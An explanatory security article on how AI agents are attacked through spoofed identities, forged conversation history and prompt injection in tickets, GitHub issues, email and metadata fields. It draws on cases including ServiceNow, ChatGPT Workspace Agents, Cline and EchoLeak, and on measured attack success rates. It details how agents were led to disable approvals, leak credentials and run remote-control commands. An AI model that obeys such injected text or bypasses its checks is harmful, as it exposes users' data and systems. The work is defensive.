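The developers had added the second comparison on purpose. The function returned the type of match, with "name" as one of three possible values, and the tests confirmed that matching by name worked. The fix removed the display name from the function's inputs and "name" from its possible results, so the compiler now reports an error in any code that still expects a match by name. According to OSV's *Nextcloud Talk allowlist bypass via actor.name display name spoofing* (2026), the flaw affected only an optional plugin, in versions up to 2026.2.2, and version 2026.2.6 has the fix.

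The Telegram adapter had a similar fallback. Telegram gives each account a permanent number and also lets the user register a username. Usernames are unique, so an attacker can't copy one as he could on Nextcloud. But users can give up or transfer a username, and someone else can then hold it. If the shop lists `@alice` and Alice later drops that name, the next person to claim it can talk to the agent, even though nobody at the shop has changed anything.

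One of the adapter's tests, whose title began "allows group messages from senders in allowFrom (by username)", checked that the adapter processed such a message once. When the developers fixed the flaw, they changed "allows" to "blocks" in the title and changed the expected number of calls from one to zero. The old test had passed because the code did what its developers intended, so tests based on the same intention could not have revealed the flaw.

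The fix removed the username comparison. That change alone would have locked out every legitimate user listed by username, so OpenClaw extended its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up each listed username on Telegram and replace it with the account's number. OSV's *OpenClaw Telegram allowlist authorization accepted mutable usernames* (2026) describes this step as best-effort and notes that it needs the bot's access token. The lookup finds only the current holder of a username. If the username now belongs to someone else, the repair gives that person a permanent entry, so operators should confirm the new numbers with the people they meant to admit.

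OSV lists the Nextcloud flaw at 9.3 and the Telegram flaw at 6.9 on version 4 of the CVSS scale. It makes sense to rate the Nextcloud flaw higher, because changing a display name is much easier than acquiring an abandoned username. But both attacks are rated equally easy, and the Telegram flaw scores lower because its damage is rated lower, even though an intruder would reach the same kind of agent with the same tools.

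Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared function for choosing the identifier would have prevented all 13 flaws. Later advisories support them. In June 2026, OSV's *Privilege Escalation via Mutable Discord Display Names in allowFrom* (2026) described display-name matching on Discord, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.5.7. On 2 July, OSV listed the same weakness for Slack, and GitLab published an entry covering Matrix. Discord and Matrix were already among the platforms in the earlier set. GitLab's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026), since withdrawn, describes how OpenClaw matched Nextcloud Talk rooms by name instead of by their stable tokens, although two rooms can have the same name.

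### Other ways past the allowlist

Even when identifiers are permanent, a program has to check the one that identifies the sender. OpenClaw's command allowlist is meant for senders, but OpenClaw also checked it against a field that identifies the sender in a direct message and the conversation in a group. If an operator had put a channel's identifier on the list, everyone in that channel could give commands, according to OSV's *OpenClaw's commands.allowFrom sender authorization accepted conversation identifiers via ctx.From* (2026). Since version 2026.2.23, OpenClaw uses this field only when the proper sender fields are missing and the value doesn't look like a conversation identifier.

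The check also has to run on every route. When a user taps a button under a bot's message, Telegram sends the bot a callback instead of an ordinary message. On 2 July 2026, GitLab published an advisory on callbacks that could skip OpenClaw's command allowlist. For some callbacks, OpenClaw could mark the user as an authorized sender before it applied the list, so permanent numbers gave no protection on this route. The advisory rates the flaw 8.6, and version 2026.5.6 fixes it.

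Anyone who can edit an allowlist can add themselves to it. OpenClaw allows only clients with administrator rights to change its configuration directly. But according to OSV, a client with only write permission could change the same settings by sending the chat command `/allowlist`, which did not check the client's rights again. The developers fixed this in version 2026.3.24.

### Linking accounts by email address

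Organizations that let employees reach internal software through a chat program have to link each chat user to an internal account. ServiceNow, whose software handles IT support and other staff requests, has a chatbot called Virtual Agent that works this way. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that outsiders could impersonate any ServiceNow user to the chatbot if they knew the user's email address.

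Virtual Agent checks an outside message in two stages. The connecting program presents a fixed secret, and an automatic linking step then matches the outside user to a ServiceNow account. ServiceNow had shipped several new connections for AI agents that used the same secret in every customer's installation and required only an email address for the linking step. Anyone with the secret could therefore supply an employee's email address, and Virtual Agent would treat the rest of the conversation as that employee's. The attacker did not need the employee's password or have to pass single sign-on or multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone).

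AppOmni considered the impersonation alone a fairly small risk. An attacker could message a human support worker in an administrator's name, but the reply would go to a preset address outside the attacker's control. The AI agents made the risk much greater. ServiceNow had built the new connections so that outside agents could reach its own agents through A2A. The A2A endpoint requires a ServiceNow account, but it only converts each request to Virtual Agent's format and adds it to Virtual Agent's queue. Costello could bypass that endpoint by sending a request in the converted format to Virtual Agent's own interface, which didn't require an account.

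One of the example agents ServiceNow installed with the product could create records in any table. Acting as an administrator, Costello had it create a new user and give that user the administrator role. The agent asked for confirmation before each change. He couldn't see the questions, but he could wait 8 to 10 seconds and send another message telling the agent to proceed. Asking for approval in the same conversation doesn't protect against someone who has already taken over the user's side of it.

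AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it within a week. ServiceNow's account in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026) confirms that an outsider without a login could impersonate another user and "perform the operations that the impersonated user is entitled to perform", but does not mention the shared secret or the email-based link. ServiceNow rated the flaw 9.3. *CVE-2025-12420 Detail*, from the database run by the US standards agency NIST, gives no separate NIST assessment. On 14 January 2026, two days after the record was published, the US cybersecurity agency CISA marked the flaw as having no known exploitation. AppOmni calls it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but AppOmni sells protection for ServiceNow agents, and its evidence is a demonstration, not an attack on a customer.

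ServiceNow replaced the secret and removed the example agent. AppOmni points out that customers can still build connections with the same weakness and recommends multi-factor authentication whenever an outside user links to an account. This requires both changing the setting and having the script that makes the link carry out the second check. AppOmni also advises customers to switch off unused agents, since Costello could reach an agent that was active but not assigned to any chat channel.

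The shop could make a similar mistake with its helpdesk if its program linked tickets to customer accounts by an email address typed into a form. Anyone who knew a customer's address could then ask for refunds in her name. A login at the shop, or a one-time link sent to the address on file, would be better evidence that the customer sent the ticket.

### Valid sessions without intent

A request can come from a user's account without the user intending to make it. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, which the browser includes in later requests to that site. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker's link or web page makes the browser send a request to the site, and the included cookie makes it look like the user's own.

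Suppose the shop's administration page issued a refund whenever a logged-in employee opened a particular address. A customer could put that address in a ticket and wait for an employee to click it. The usual defence is an unguessable value that the site puts in its own forms and requires with every request to change something. Another website can't read this value, so it can't build a complete request.

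Zenity Labs' *AgentForger Part 1* describes a related flaw in ChatGPT's Workspace Agents, which work with a company's email, files and chat. An employee normally creates an agent by describing it to a builder, then reviews its tools and approval settings, tests it and publishes it. The builder's web address could carry an opening instruction, which the page submitted automatically when it loaded. The attack used a link to the real ChatGPT site and worked if the victim was logged in, had access to Workspace Agents and had connected at least one service, such as Outlook.

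After one click, the builder created an agent in the victim's account and attached the services she had connected before. No new consent screen appeared, because she had already authorized them. By default, the agent would have had to ask her before sending an email, but the builder followed an instruction to change that setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask". It then started a preview, which ran the new agent live on her real accounts. Zenity Labs also had the builder publish the agent with hourly schedules staggered five minutes apart, so the agent checked her inbox every five minutes for further orders from the attacker. In one of these follow-up tests, the agent found a database password in Slack and emailed it out, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

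The usual CSRF defence, which requires an unguessable value in each request, would probably not have helped. OpenAI's own page submitted the instruction, so it would have supplied that value too. The page should have shown the instruction to the employee and waited for her to send it.

Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026. OpenAI accepted the report the next day and fixed the flaw on 8 June by removing the parameter from the address. Zenity disclosed the flaw publicly on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, there is no evidence that anyone had abused it.

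The second cause Zenity Labs identifies is that instructions given to the builder could also change its approval settings. Removing the parameter stops an attacker from using a link to start the builder, but a harmful instruction that reached the builder another way could still switch off approvals. A safer design would let only the user change these settings, on a separate screen that the builder can't operate.

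### Forged conversation history

A language model doesn't remember earlier calls, so the application sends it the session's history, including its previous replies and tool results, with each new message. Some applications keep this history on their own server, while others keep it in the user's browser, which sends it back each time. If the browser keeps the history, a user with a valid login can edit it before sending his own message, adding a reply the model never gave or a result no tool produced.

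*From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) illustrates the danger with Varda, a fictional AI travel agent created for the security company Akamai. Varda can search for flights, take payments and issue bookings. Its instructions forbid it to confirm a booking without a record of successful payment, but the model checks for that record in the conversation.

The attacker starts by asking Varda for actions near the limits of what it allows, and its refusals reveal the payment rule. He then learns the names of its tools and finds that the booking tool requires a transaction identifier, which normally comes from the payment tool. He can now write a payment result that looks right and insert it into the history. The model treats the payment as already made and goes straight to the booking.

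Varda is fictional, so the example can't show how many real applications accept history from their users or how often their models would treat a forged entry as real, but the weakness is easy to check for. An application should store the history on its server and accept only the newest message from the user. If the browser has to store the history, the server can attach an HMAC and reject an edited copy. A user could still send back an older, genuine copy, perhaps one from before a refund, so the server also needs to record which copy is current.

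### Checking authority behind the tool

Amit mainly recommends that every tool validate its inputs independently and leave no critical business decision to the model. In Varda's case, the booking service should look up the transaction in the payment database before issuing a ticket. An invented identifier would fail that check, however convincing the history was. The service should also check that the payment belongs to the same customer, covers the price and hasn't already paid for another flight. Otherwise, the attacker could reuse a real identifier.

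The shop needs the same kind of check in its refund service, the program that handles the agent's tool call. So far it has checked only that order 81 exists and that the amount is no more than 200 euros. It also needs to know who asked for the refund. The receiving program has already identified the sender, so the agent's runtime can attach that identity to the tool call in a field that the model can't write. If the model filled in that field, a customer could try to persuade it to enter the owner's name.

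The refund service can then apply the shop's rules to each sender:

| Sender | Evidence of identity | What the sender may do | What the refund service checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Signed webhook | Report a double charge | The payment record shows two charges and no refund |
| Customer | Login at the shop | Ask for a refund on her own order | The order is hers, and the shop's records contain a valid reason |
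| Courier's agent | Its own credential | Report a lost parcel | This courier carried the parcel, and the shop has accepted the loss |
| Owner | Permanent account number | Propose a refund | The owner has approved it on the administration page |

Suppose a customer writes that a manager has approved a refund of 120 euros for order 81, and the model treats the claim as true. It calls the refund tool with the right order and amount. The refund service checks the shop's own records for an approval, finds none, and rejects the request. The result would be the same if the customer had forged an earlier message in which the agent confirmed the approval.

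The owner's approval has to come from outside the conversation with the agent. In the ServiceNow demonstration, the attacker could approve the agent's actions because he was already acting as the administrator in the chat. At the shop, someone who took over the owner's chat account could propose a refund but would still need a separate login to approve it. The administration page should require a second factor at login, protect against CSRF, and show the order and the amount next to the approval button.

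These checks are only as reliable as the shop's records. If an attacker takes over the courier's agent and reports that the parcel for order 81 is lost, the refund service can confirm that this courier carried the parcel, but not that it is missing. If the shop accepts these reports automatically, the refund service will treat the false report as a valid reason for a refund. The shop could ask the customer whether the parcel arrived, but a customer working with the attacker would confirm the loss. For expensive orders, an employee could check the courier's tracking history before the shop accepts the loss. A daily limit on automatic refunds for lost parcels would cap the cost of any false reports the shop still accepts.

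## Prompt injection inside genuine messages

The refund service can reject a payment that the shop's records do not support. But the agent has other tools, and a customer can influence how it uses them just by writing a ticket.

Suppose the customer who placed order 81 logs in to the helpdesk and opens a ticket. The resulting webhook correctly passes every check on its signature, timestamp, event identifier and account. The first paragraph of the ticket is an ordinary complaint about a damaged parcel. The second imitates an internal note from the shop's staff and tells the agent to record that an employee has inspected the damage and then refund the order.

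If the agent can only request refunds, the refund service will find no record of an inspection and reject the request. But a support agent may well be able to write case notes too. If the refund service treats those notes as part of the shop's records, the agent can create the evidence just before the service checks for it. The refund service should therefore rely only on records that the agent can't write. Even then, the ticket could contain an instruction that doesn't involve a refund, such as one to include another customer's address in the reply.

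The helpdesk signs whatever its users write, so its signature only guarantees that the hostile paragraph arrives unaltered. The signature is more useful afterwards, when the shop wants to identify and close the account that sent the ticket. That may deter a customer who has given the shop her name and address, but it matters much less on a platform where anyone can open a free account.

### From a public issue to a repository's credentials

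On the code host GitHub, an issue is a bug report or request that users post on a project's page. Many projects receive more issues than their maintainers can read, so some have an agent sort and answer them. An outsider's text then reaches the agent in four steps:

1. A stranger opens an issue and chooses its title and body.
2. GitHub records the event and starts any workflow that the project runs on new issues. A workflow is a file of automated steps, which GitHub's own service, GitHub Actions, carries out.
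3. The workflow puts the title and body into a model's prompt, with a request to label or answer the issue.
4. The model calls tools, using credentials that the workflow supplies.

GitHub both creates the event and starts the workflow, so there is no forged sender to detect. The event is also accurate, since somebody did open an issue.

Daelman described this pattern in *PromptPwnd*, written for the security company Aikido in December 2025. His main example was the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. Its workflow copied the issue's title and body into environment variables before adding them to the prompt. This is a sound defence against an older attack, in which text from an issue becomes part of a shell command, but it did not prevent prompt injection because the model still read the text.

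The agent had access to three credentials: a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud access token, and a GitHub token that could read and change issues and pull requests (proposed code changes). Its tools could only print text and view, edit and comment on issues. Daelman wrote an issue with hidden instructions, and the model replaced the issue's text with the Gemini key and the GitHub token. On a public repository, anyone could then have read them. Even a permission as minor as editing issues can expose an agent's secrets, because the edit publishes whatever the agent writes.

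Daelman ran the test on a private copy of the repository with test credentials and obtained no valid Google tokens. Google fixed the workflow within four days of his report.

The equivalent GitHub actions for Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have a safer default. They run only when the person who triggers them has write permission on the repository. Each has a setting that lets anyone trigger it. Daelman found that with this setting on in the Claude action, an attacker who could start the workflow could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. Leaving the issue's text out of the prompt did not prevent this, because Claude fetched the text with its tools. The Codex action is harder to misconfigure, since a second protective setting also has to be wrong.

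It is harder to judge how common the problem is. Aikido says at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected but does not name them, and it had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows it found. It also sells a scanner for this fault. The summary of Aikido's article calls the work the first confirmed demonstration that prompt injection can compromise automated build systems. The body of the article makes a more modest claim that is easier to defend, calling it "one of the first verified instances", wording that CyberScoop attributes to Daelman.

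### The Cline case

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with a reported five million installations. On 21 December 2025, a few weeks after Aikido's article, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude answered new issues. They turned on the setting that let anyone trigger it and gave Claude access to a command shell.

Security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan) found the flaw within days. *Clinejection* explains that the maintainers had limited the workflow's GitHub token, and that the only secret the agent could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's service. An attacker could reach the more valuable secrets through a cache, where GitHub workflows can store downloaded packages to save time. Every workflow on a project's main branch shares the same cache.

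An attacker could write an issue title that got the model to install a package containing the attacker's code. That code could replace the genuine cache entries with altered ones. At about 02:00 UTC each day, another workflow loaded the cache and published a test version of Cline. The altered entries would run in that workflow, which held the publishing tokens for Microsoft's and OpenVSX's extension stores and for npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The tokens for test versions could also publish the versions that ordinary users install.

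Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted code in every attempt when adnanthekhan tested the first step in a copy of the repository. He doesn't give the number of attempts. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, wrote to Cline three more times without getting a useful answer, and published it on 9 February.

Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens. In *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, Rizwan (2026) admits that Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Staff checked their work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told adnanthekhan that he held working npm and OpenVSX credentials. Adnanthekhan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything. On 17 February someone used the exposed npm token to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program.

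The release added only a script that installed OpenClaw, and the program itself was byte-for-byte the same as the previous version. Cline took about eight hours to replace the release. The editor extensions, which most of the concern had been about, were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) quoted Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its gateway. However, an attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse.

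In this case, a token is known to have been stolen and misused. Prompt injection is a likely but unproven explanation for the theft. Between 31 January and 3 February, the nightly workflows failed in a way that matches the traces of a cache-poisoning tool adnanthekhan had released. He considers the issue workflow the most obvious way in but says the attacker's actual route is unclear. Cline's account explains how the flaw would have allowed the theft but does not identify the issue that carried the instructions, and the thief remains unidentified.

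Cline addressed each step of the attack. It removed the issue agent and says any successor will have read-only access and no shell. Its release workflows no longer use the cache. It has stopped using long-lived npm tokens, and each release now carries a cryptographic statement of the source code and workflow that produced it. Rizwan compares the original design to giving every GitHub user a shell. A model might refuse some requests that a shell would execute, but Claude refused none in the reported tests, so the comparison is a reasonable basis for design.

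### Email and connected mailboxes

Anyone who knows an email address can send it a message, and an assistant connected to the mailbox may read that message alongside confidential files. Researchers at Aim Security showed the danger with EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their email and documents.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from Aim's disclosure. The attacker sends an employee one email. The attack begins when she asks Copilot a question and it retrieves the email together with internal material. Instructions in the email make Copilot put confidential details into a web address in its answer. When her program displays the answer, it tries to load an image from that address, which triggers the transfer of the details to the attacker. The attack is called "zero-click" because she doesn't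 have to open the email or follow a link, although she does have to use Copilot.

Microsoft had anticipated much of this, and the attack had to get past several defences:

- A classifier looked for injected instructions. The email passed because it read like a business request to its human recipient.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed one of the formats in which a link can appear.
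- A browser rule blocked images from unapproved domains. The attack used an approved Microsoft Teams service that would fetch a page from any address it received, so the service itself delivered the details to the attacker.

Copilot had no tool for sending email, so a list of its tools would have suggested that it could not send data to a stranger. But the program that displayed its answers could send data through the Teams service, and did so automatically. The shop therefore also needs to protect the page where employees read the refund agent's replies.

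Aim reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the disclosure on 11 June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized" to extract data from a production system, although the people who extracted the data were researchers.

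ShadowLeak, described in the same threat analysis, worked against ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. An email contained instructions, hidden from human readers, to find sensitive information in the inbox and visit a web address that included it. With EchoLeak, the employee's own program had started the transfer by calling the Teams service, which then contacted the attacker's address. With ShadowLeak, the research agent made the request from the provider's side, so a company that monitored its employees' browsers and laptops might have seen nothing. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was gone by early August. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* stresses that ShadowLeak, like EchoLeak, was not evidence of a campaign against real victims. The security company Radware later demonstrated a related attack,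 ZombieAgent, which OpenAI fixed in December 2025.

### Fields that nobody meant as instructions

Frameworks give the model names, labels and log entries as well as the message body, and outsiders can often write those too. A developer who worries about injection will probably think of the body first.

Suwansathit and colleagues describe four OpenClaw advisories of this kind. In the first, a Slack channel's topic and description reached the system prompt. In the second, the framework included headers from the logs of Sentry, an error-monitoring service, word for word. In the third, the names of linked resources appeared to the model as part of its memory, and in the fourth, parts of file paths entered the description of its workspace. In each case, the developers treated the field as information to pass along and did not consider that its author might phrase it as an instruction.

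The Slack flaw is the best documented, but its records differ on how serious it was. GCVE's *GHSA-782P-5FR5-7FJ8* (2026) describes the flaw as remote code execution in its title, but its text describes a weaker effect. The flaw let untrusted data be treated as system input, and a successful injection could lead to unintended tool calls or exposed data if the operator had enabled tools. OSV's *CVE-2026-24764* (2026) repeats the title but gives the flaw a low severity score of 3.7. That score assumes that the attacker already has an account, the attack is difficult, a user has to take some part in it, and the damage is slight. This seems fair for an agent that answers questions in a company's private workspace, but it is too low for one that runs shell commands in a workspace with outside guests.

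OpenClaw fixed the Slack flaw in version 2026.2.3. Removing a channel's topic from the system prompt takes away authority the topic shouldn't have had, but the topic can still contain an instruction if it reaches the model by another route.

Only 11 of the 470 advisories in the OpenClaw collection concern the model's context. The low count probably reflects what people report more than how often these problems occur. A missing signature check is plainly a bug, whereas a file name in a prompt looks like a normal feature until somebody abuses it. The project's policy of closing most reports of prompt injection would also keep the number low.

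The refund agent also receives fields like these. A customer who complains about a damaged parcel may attach a photograph with a file name she chose. She also chose the name on her account, and she may have typed delivery instructions that the courier's system repeats in every status message. If the shop's developers mark only the ticket's text as coming from outside, all these fields reach the model unmarked.

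### How the channels differ

| Channel | Who can write to it | Does a person see the text first? | What the agent could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpdesk ticket | Any customer | Not if the agent answers on arrival | Refund tool, order records, perhaps case notes |
| Issue on a public repository | Anyone with a GitHub account | No, in the Gemini CLI and Cline workflows | Three credentials at Gemini CLI; a shell and a shared cache at Cline |
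| Email | Anyone who knows the address | Possibly, but the assistant doesn't wait for it | The user's mail and, with Copilot, her files |
| Slack channel topic | Members who may edit it | Members can see it, but nobody has to approve it | Whatever tools the operator has enabled |
| File and resource names | Whoever names the item | Often, but few people read them closely | Whatever tools the operator has enabled |

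Public issues expose the agent to the largest number of possible attackers, and no person reads them before the agent starts. If the agent answers in public, the attacker can also see how it responded and open another issue with different wording. Someone who attacks by email usually gets no reply and has to guess whether the message worked.

Human review would offer limited protection. EchoLeak's email looked like routine business, and ShadowLeak's instructions were invisible on the screen. A maintainer could require an employee to approve each issue before the agent reads it, but the employee would have to see the raw text, including anything the web page hides. Reviewing every issue would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

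Operators have more control over the last column of the table than over the others. A shop can't stop customers from writing tickets, and a public project wants strangers to report bugs. But both can decide which credentials the agent can access when it reads those messages. At Cline, removing the shell would have closed the described route, even with the same model and with strangers still able to open issues.

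### Success rates against 2026 models

The demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often, because a researcher who reports one success may have tried many times. Two papers from 2026 measured success rates systematically, with different kinds of attacker.

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could use email to plant a false fact or preference in an agent's long-term memory. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, its visible reply didn't reveal the attack, and the memory changed what the agent did in a later session. The researchers ran a real mail server and put one hostile email among ordinary ones.

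The attacker can send only one email and gets no feedback from the victim, so he does all his adapting beforehand. The researchers built a local imitation of a personal agent, automatically scored thousands of words of its behaviour, and trained a language model to write emails that scored well. They then used this model on 56 cases excluded from its training.

When the agent checked the inbox on a schedule, with no user present, the attack succeeded in 87.5% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and in 71.4% against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user had asked for the check and could read the reply, the rates were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five handwritten attacks that used well-known tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, failed every time against both models. A developer who tested an agent only with familiar attacks like these would have concluded that it was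 safe.

Ordinary automated search did not do much better against the stronger model. One method revised each email up to 50 times against the imitation agent. It reached a 40% success rate on GPT-5.4 in background runs and 0% on Sonnet 4.6, although the researchers tried it on only 20 cases. So training the attacker in advance made the difference on Sonnet 4.6. Training takes more skill and computing power than writing an email by hand, but the attacker only has to do it once and can then produce a new email for each victim.

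A model can score low in this test without resisting the attack. With a user present, the attack's success rate against MiniMax-M2.5, a cheaper model, was only 21.4%. The agent had saved the false memory in 98.2% of cases, but the model tended to write its private reasoning into its replies, where the user could see what had happened. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such attacks may be harder to notice with models that reveal less in their replies.

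*AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) covers more channels. Its 215 scenarios involve 24 workplace services, and the hostile text may be in an email, a support ticket, an issue, a calendar entry or a customer record. The user's request is always innocent. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to update a customer's record and email a summary to the account's owner. An injected note in the record gives a different address for this customer's summaries, and the agent sends the summary there. The note supplies a plausible detail where the user's request left room for interpretation, without ordering the agent to ignore anything.

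This attacker gets five attempts per scenario. The language model Claude Haiku 4.5 writes each attempt, using the reason the last one failed to revise it. The attacker succeeded least often against Sonnet 4.6, at 32.1%. Its success rate was 63.7% to 72.6% against three versions of GPT-5.4, 79.5% against Haiku 4.5 itself, and 78.6% to 81.4% against three Google Gemini models.

Those figures overstate everyday risk. The researchers started with 1,731 scenarios, kept only those in which an attack on Haiku 4.5 had at least partly worked, and counted partial successes in the results. They acknowledge that the rates are an upper bound and ask readers to rely on the order of the models instead. The order also needs some care, because selecting scenarios in which Haiku had already failed probably raises Haiku's rate more than the other models' rates. The 47.4-point gap between Haiku and Sonnet, which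 the paper attributes to training, may therefore partly come from the selection. Both researchers work at StackOne Technologies, and the paper also presents a detector they trained on the same kind of attack.

Retries helped attackers, but 64.8% of successful attacks worked on the first attempt. In a smaller comparison, allowing retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt. Letting the attacker learn from each failure added another 8.3 points, but that gain was within the margin of error.

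The attack success rate against Sonnet 4.6 is 32.1% in one paper and 71.4% in the other, and the higher figure comes from the attacker with a single attempt. The tasks differ, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they suggest that preparation can help an attacker more than repeated attempts, and that a success rate is hard to interpret without a description of the attacker. Neither paper tested the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released.

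Even a much lower success rate would be a problem for the shop, because a customer can open more than one ticket. If each hostile ticket had a 5% chance of working and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would work is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Repeated attempts against the same model are not independent, so the true figure could be well below that. The shop could limit how many tickets an account may open in a day, which would barely affect honest customers.

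Dingeto and Leeney found that two of their five types of attack almost never worked, succeeding between 0% and 2% of the time on every model. One was meant to change the details of an action, and the other to make the agent use additional tools. They attribute the low rates to an explicit limit the user had set in these scenarios, for example that the agent should update only a description. A refund agent's standing instructions can't be that narrow, since they have to cover whatever customers write about. But the shop can give the model a narrow task for each ticket, such as naming the order and the type of complaint, and let ordinary code decide what happens next.

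## How models respond to messages from other agents

Giving each model a narrow task often means using more than one agent. Suppose the shop splits its refund agent in two. A reader agent handles tickets but has no refund tool, while a payments agent has the tool but never sees a ticket. When a ticket appears to warrant a refund, the reader agent sends a request to the payments agent. Customers can't write to the payments agent directly, but they can still influence the reader agent's requests through their tickets. Whether the split makes the shop safer depends partly on how cautiously the payments agent treats those requests.

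### Where a peer's text enters the input

In a common arrangement, an orchestrator agent divides a job among subagents, assigning each part through a tool call that contains a request in ordinary language. The framework gives each subagent its own system prompt and usually adds the request in the user role, as if a person had typed it. The subagent's answer returns to the orchestrator as a tool result. A framework can also put messages from peer agents in a shared transcript or even in the system prompt.

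A customer's words can gain authority as they pass from the reader to the payments agent. The reader receives the ticket as outside material, perhaps inside a content wrapper. It then writes a request in its own words, which reaches the payments agent as a user message, without the wrapper. Developers generally train models to give user messages more weight than tool results. The payments agent also can't tell which parts of the request come from the shop's rules and which from the customer.

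Text returned to the orchestrator has the lower rank of a tool result, but the research on role confusion suggests that a model may follow instructions in it anyway. An outside peer such as the courier's agent can also include more in its reply than the answer, and an attack on A2A called session smuggling exploits this.

### A harmful command by three routes

*The Dark Side of LLMs Agent-based Attacks for Complete Computer Takeover* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment on trust between agents. The experiment compares what models do with the same harmful command when it comes from a user, a document or another agent. Most accounts quote an early version of the paper, which tested 17 models. The current version tests 18 and reports very different numbers. The figures below come from the current version unless stated otherwise.

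The models included four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, three from Google and four from Mistral. The other five were open models, including Meta's Llama 4. Each agent had a tool that ran commands on a Linux machine. The harmful command installed a program that gave the researchers remote control of that machine, and an attempt counted as successful if the program ran.

On the first route, the researchers sent the command to the agent directly, as a user would. On the second, they hid it in a document that the agent retrieved to answer an innocent question. On the third, one agent retrieved the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent, which had the command tool and whose job was to carry out other agents' requests.

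The researchers wrote the command in three ways and combined each version with each of two messages, one demanding immediate execution and one telling the model to run the command before answering anything. They counted a model as vulnerable if any of the six resulting prompts for a route worked. Of the 18 models, 17 (94.4%) were vulnerable when the command came from the user, 15 (83.3%) when it came from the document, and all 18 when it came from the peer agent.

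The early version gave 41.2%, 52.9% and 82.4%. It relied mainly on one combination of command and message, which later proved the least effective of the six when a user sent it. The current version's much higher figures therefore reflect more attempts against each model and a partly different set of models, and do not show that models became less safe between versions. Documents were more dangerous than users in the early version but less dangerous in the current one.

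Counting every attempt in the paper's detailed results gives a more moderate picture. Across all models and prompts, the command ran in roughly 74% of attempts by the user route, 58% by the document route and 81% by the peer route. The average hides large differences between models:

| Model | From a user, of 6 | From a document, of 6 | From a peer, of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
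| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 variant | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Only about a third of the models ran the command more often for a peer than for a user. The most cautious models showed the largest increase. Llama 4 refused every time for a user but complied in four of six cases for a peer. Models that nearly always ran the command for a user could hardly run it more often for a peer.

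### Whether the peer made the difference

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply different security policies depending on who is asking, and treat other agents as trustworthy. Their design can't establish this, because other things besides the sender changed between routes.

The wording also differed between routes. On the user and document routes, the model with the command tool saw the command alongside a pushy message, and pushy wording is a familiar sign of an attack. On the peer route, the first agent removed that message and passed on only the command. No user sent the command alone, so nobody knows how often the same models would have run it for a user.

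The system prompts also differed. All of them instructed the model to work efficiently and securely, but only the peer-route prompt added that other agents would call the model to complete specific operations. A model that ran a peer agent's command was doing the job its developer had described, so its compliance is as much a sign of obedience to the system prompt as of trust in peers.

A smaller test in the same paper suggests that the wording of the messages explains the results. The researchers replaced the general command tool in three models with one that could only run `ping`, a program that checks whether a network address responds. An attacker could still attach a second command to the address. On the user and document routes, all three models passed the whole text to the tool and the attack worked. On the peer route, it failed every time because the second agent kept only the address.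 If trust in the peer explained the results, the peer route should have remained the most dangerous. The researchers attribute the failure to the limited tool and the absence of manipulative wording.

The peer route worked on all three models again when the tool was based on `find`, a file-search program that can also run other programs. The paper describes the flaw as "capability implies permission", meaning that the model runs the command because it has a tool that can. This explanation doesn't assume that models place special trust in peers, and it fits the results better than the paper's headline does.

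A cleaner experiment would keep the system prompt fixed and separately vary the wording (bare or pushy) and the stated sender (user or peer). The wording would explain most of the effect if models ran the bare command equally often for both senders, while running it more often for the peer would be evidence of trust. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may be quite different for current models.

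The finding matters to the shop even if models don't trust peers at all. In the two-agent system, one agent read the suspicious text and the other ran the command without seeing it. Splitting the work this way removed the evidence that might have made a single model refuse. The shop's payments agent would likewise receive a request for 120 euros on order 81 without the paragraph in the ticket that imitated a note from the staff.

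### How a ticket recruited a second agent

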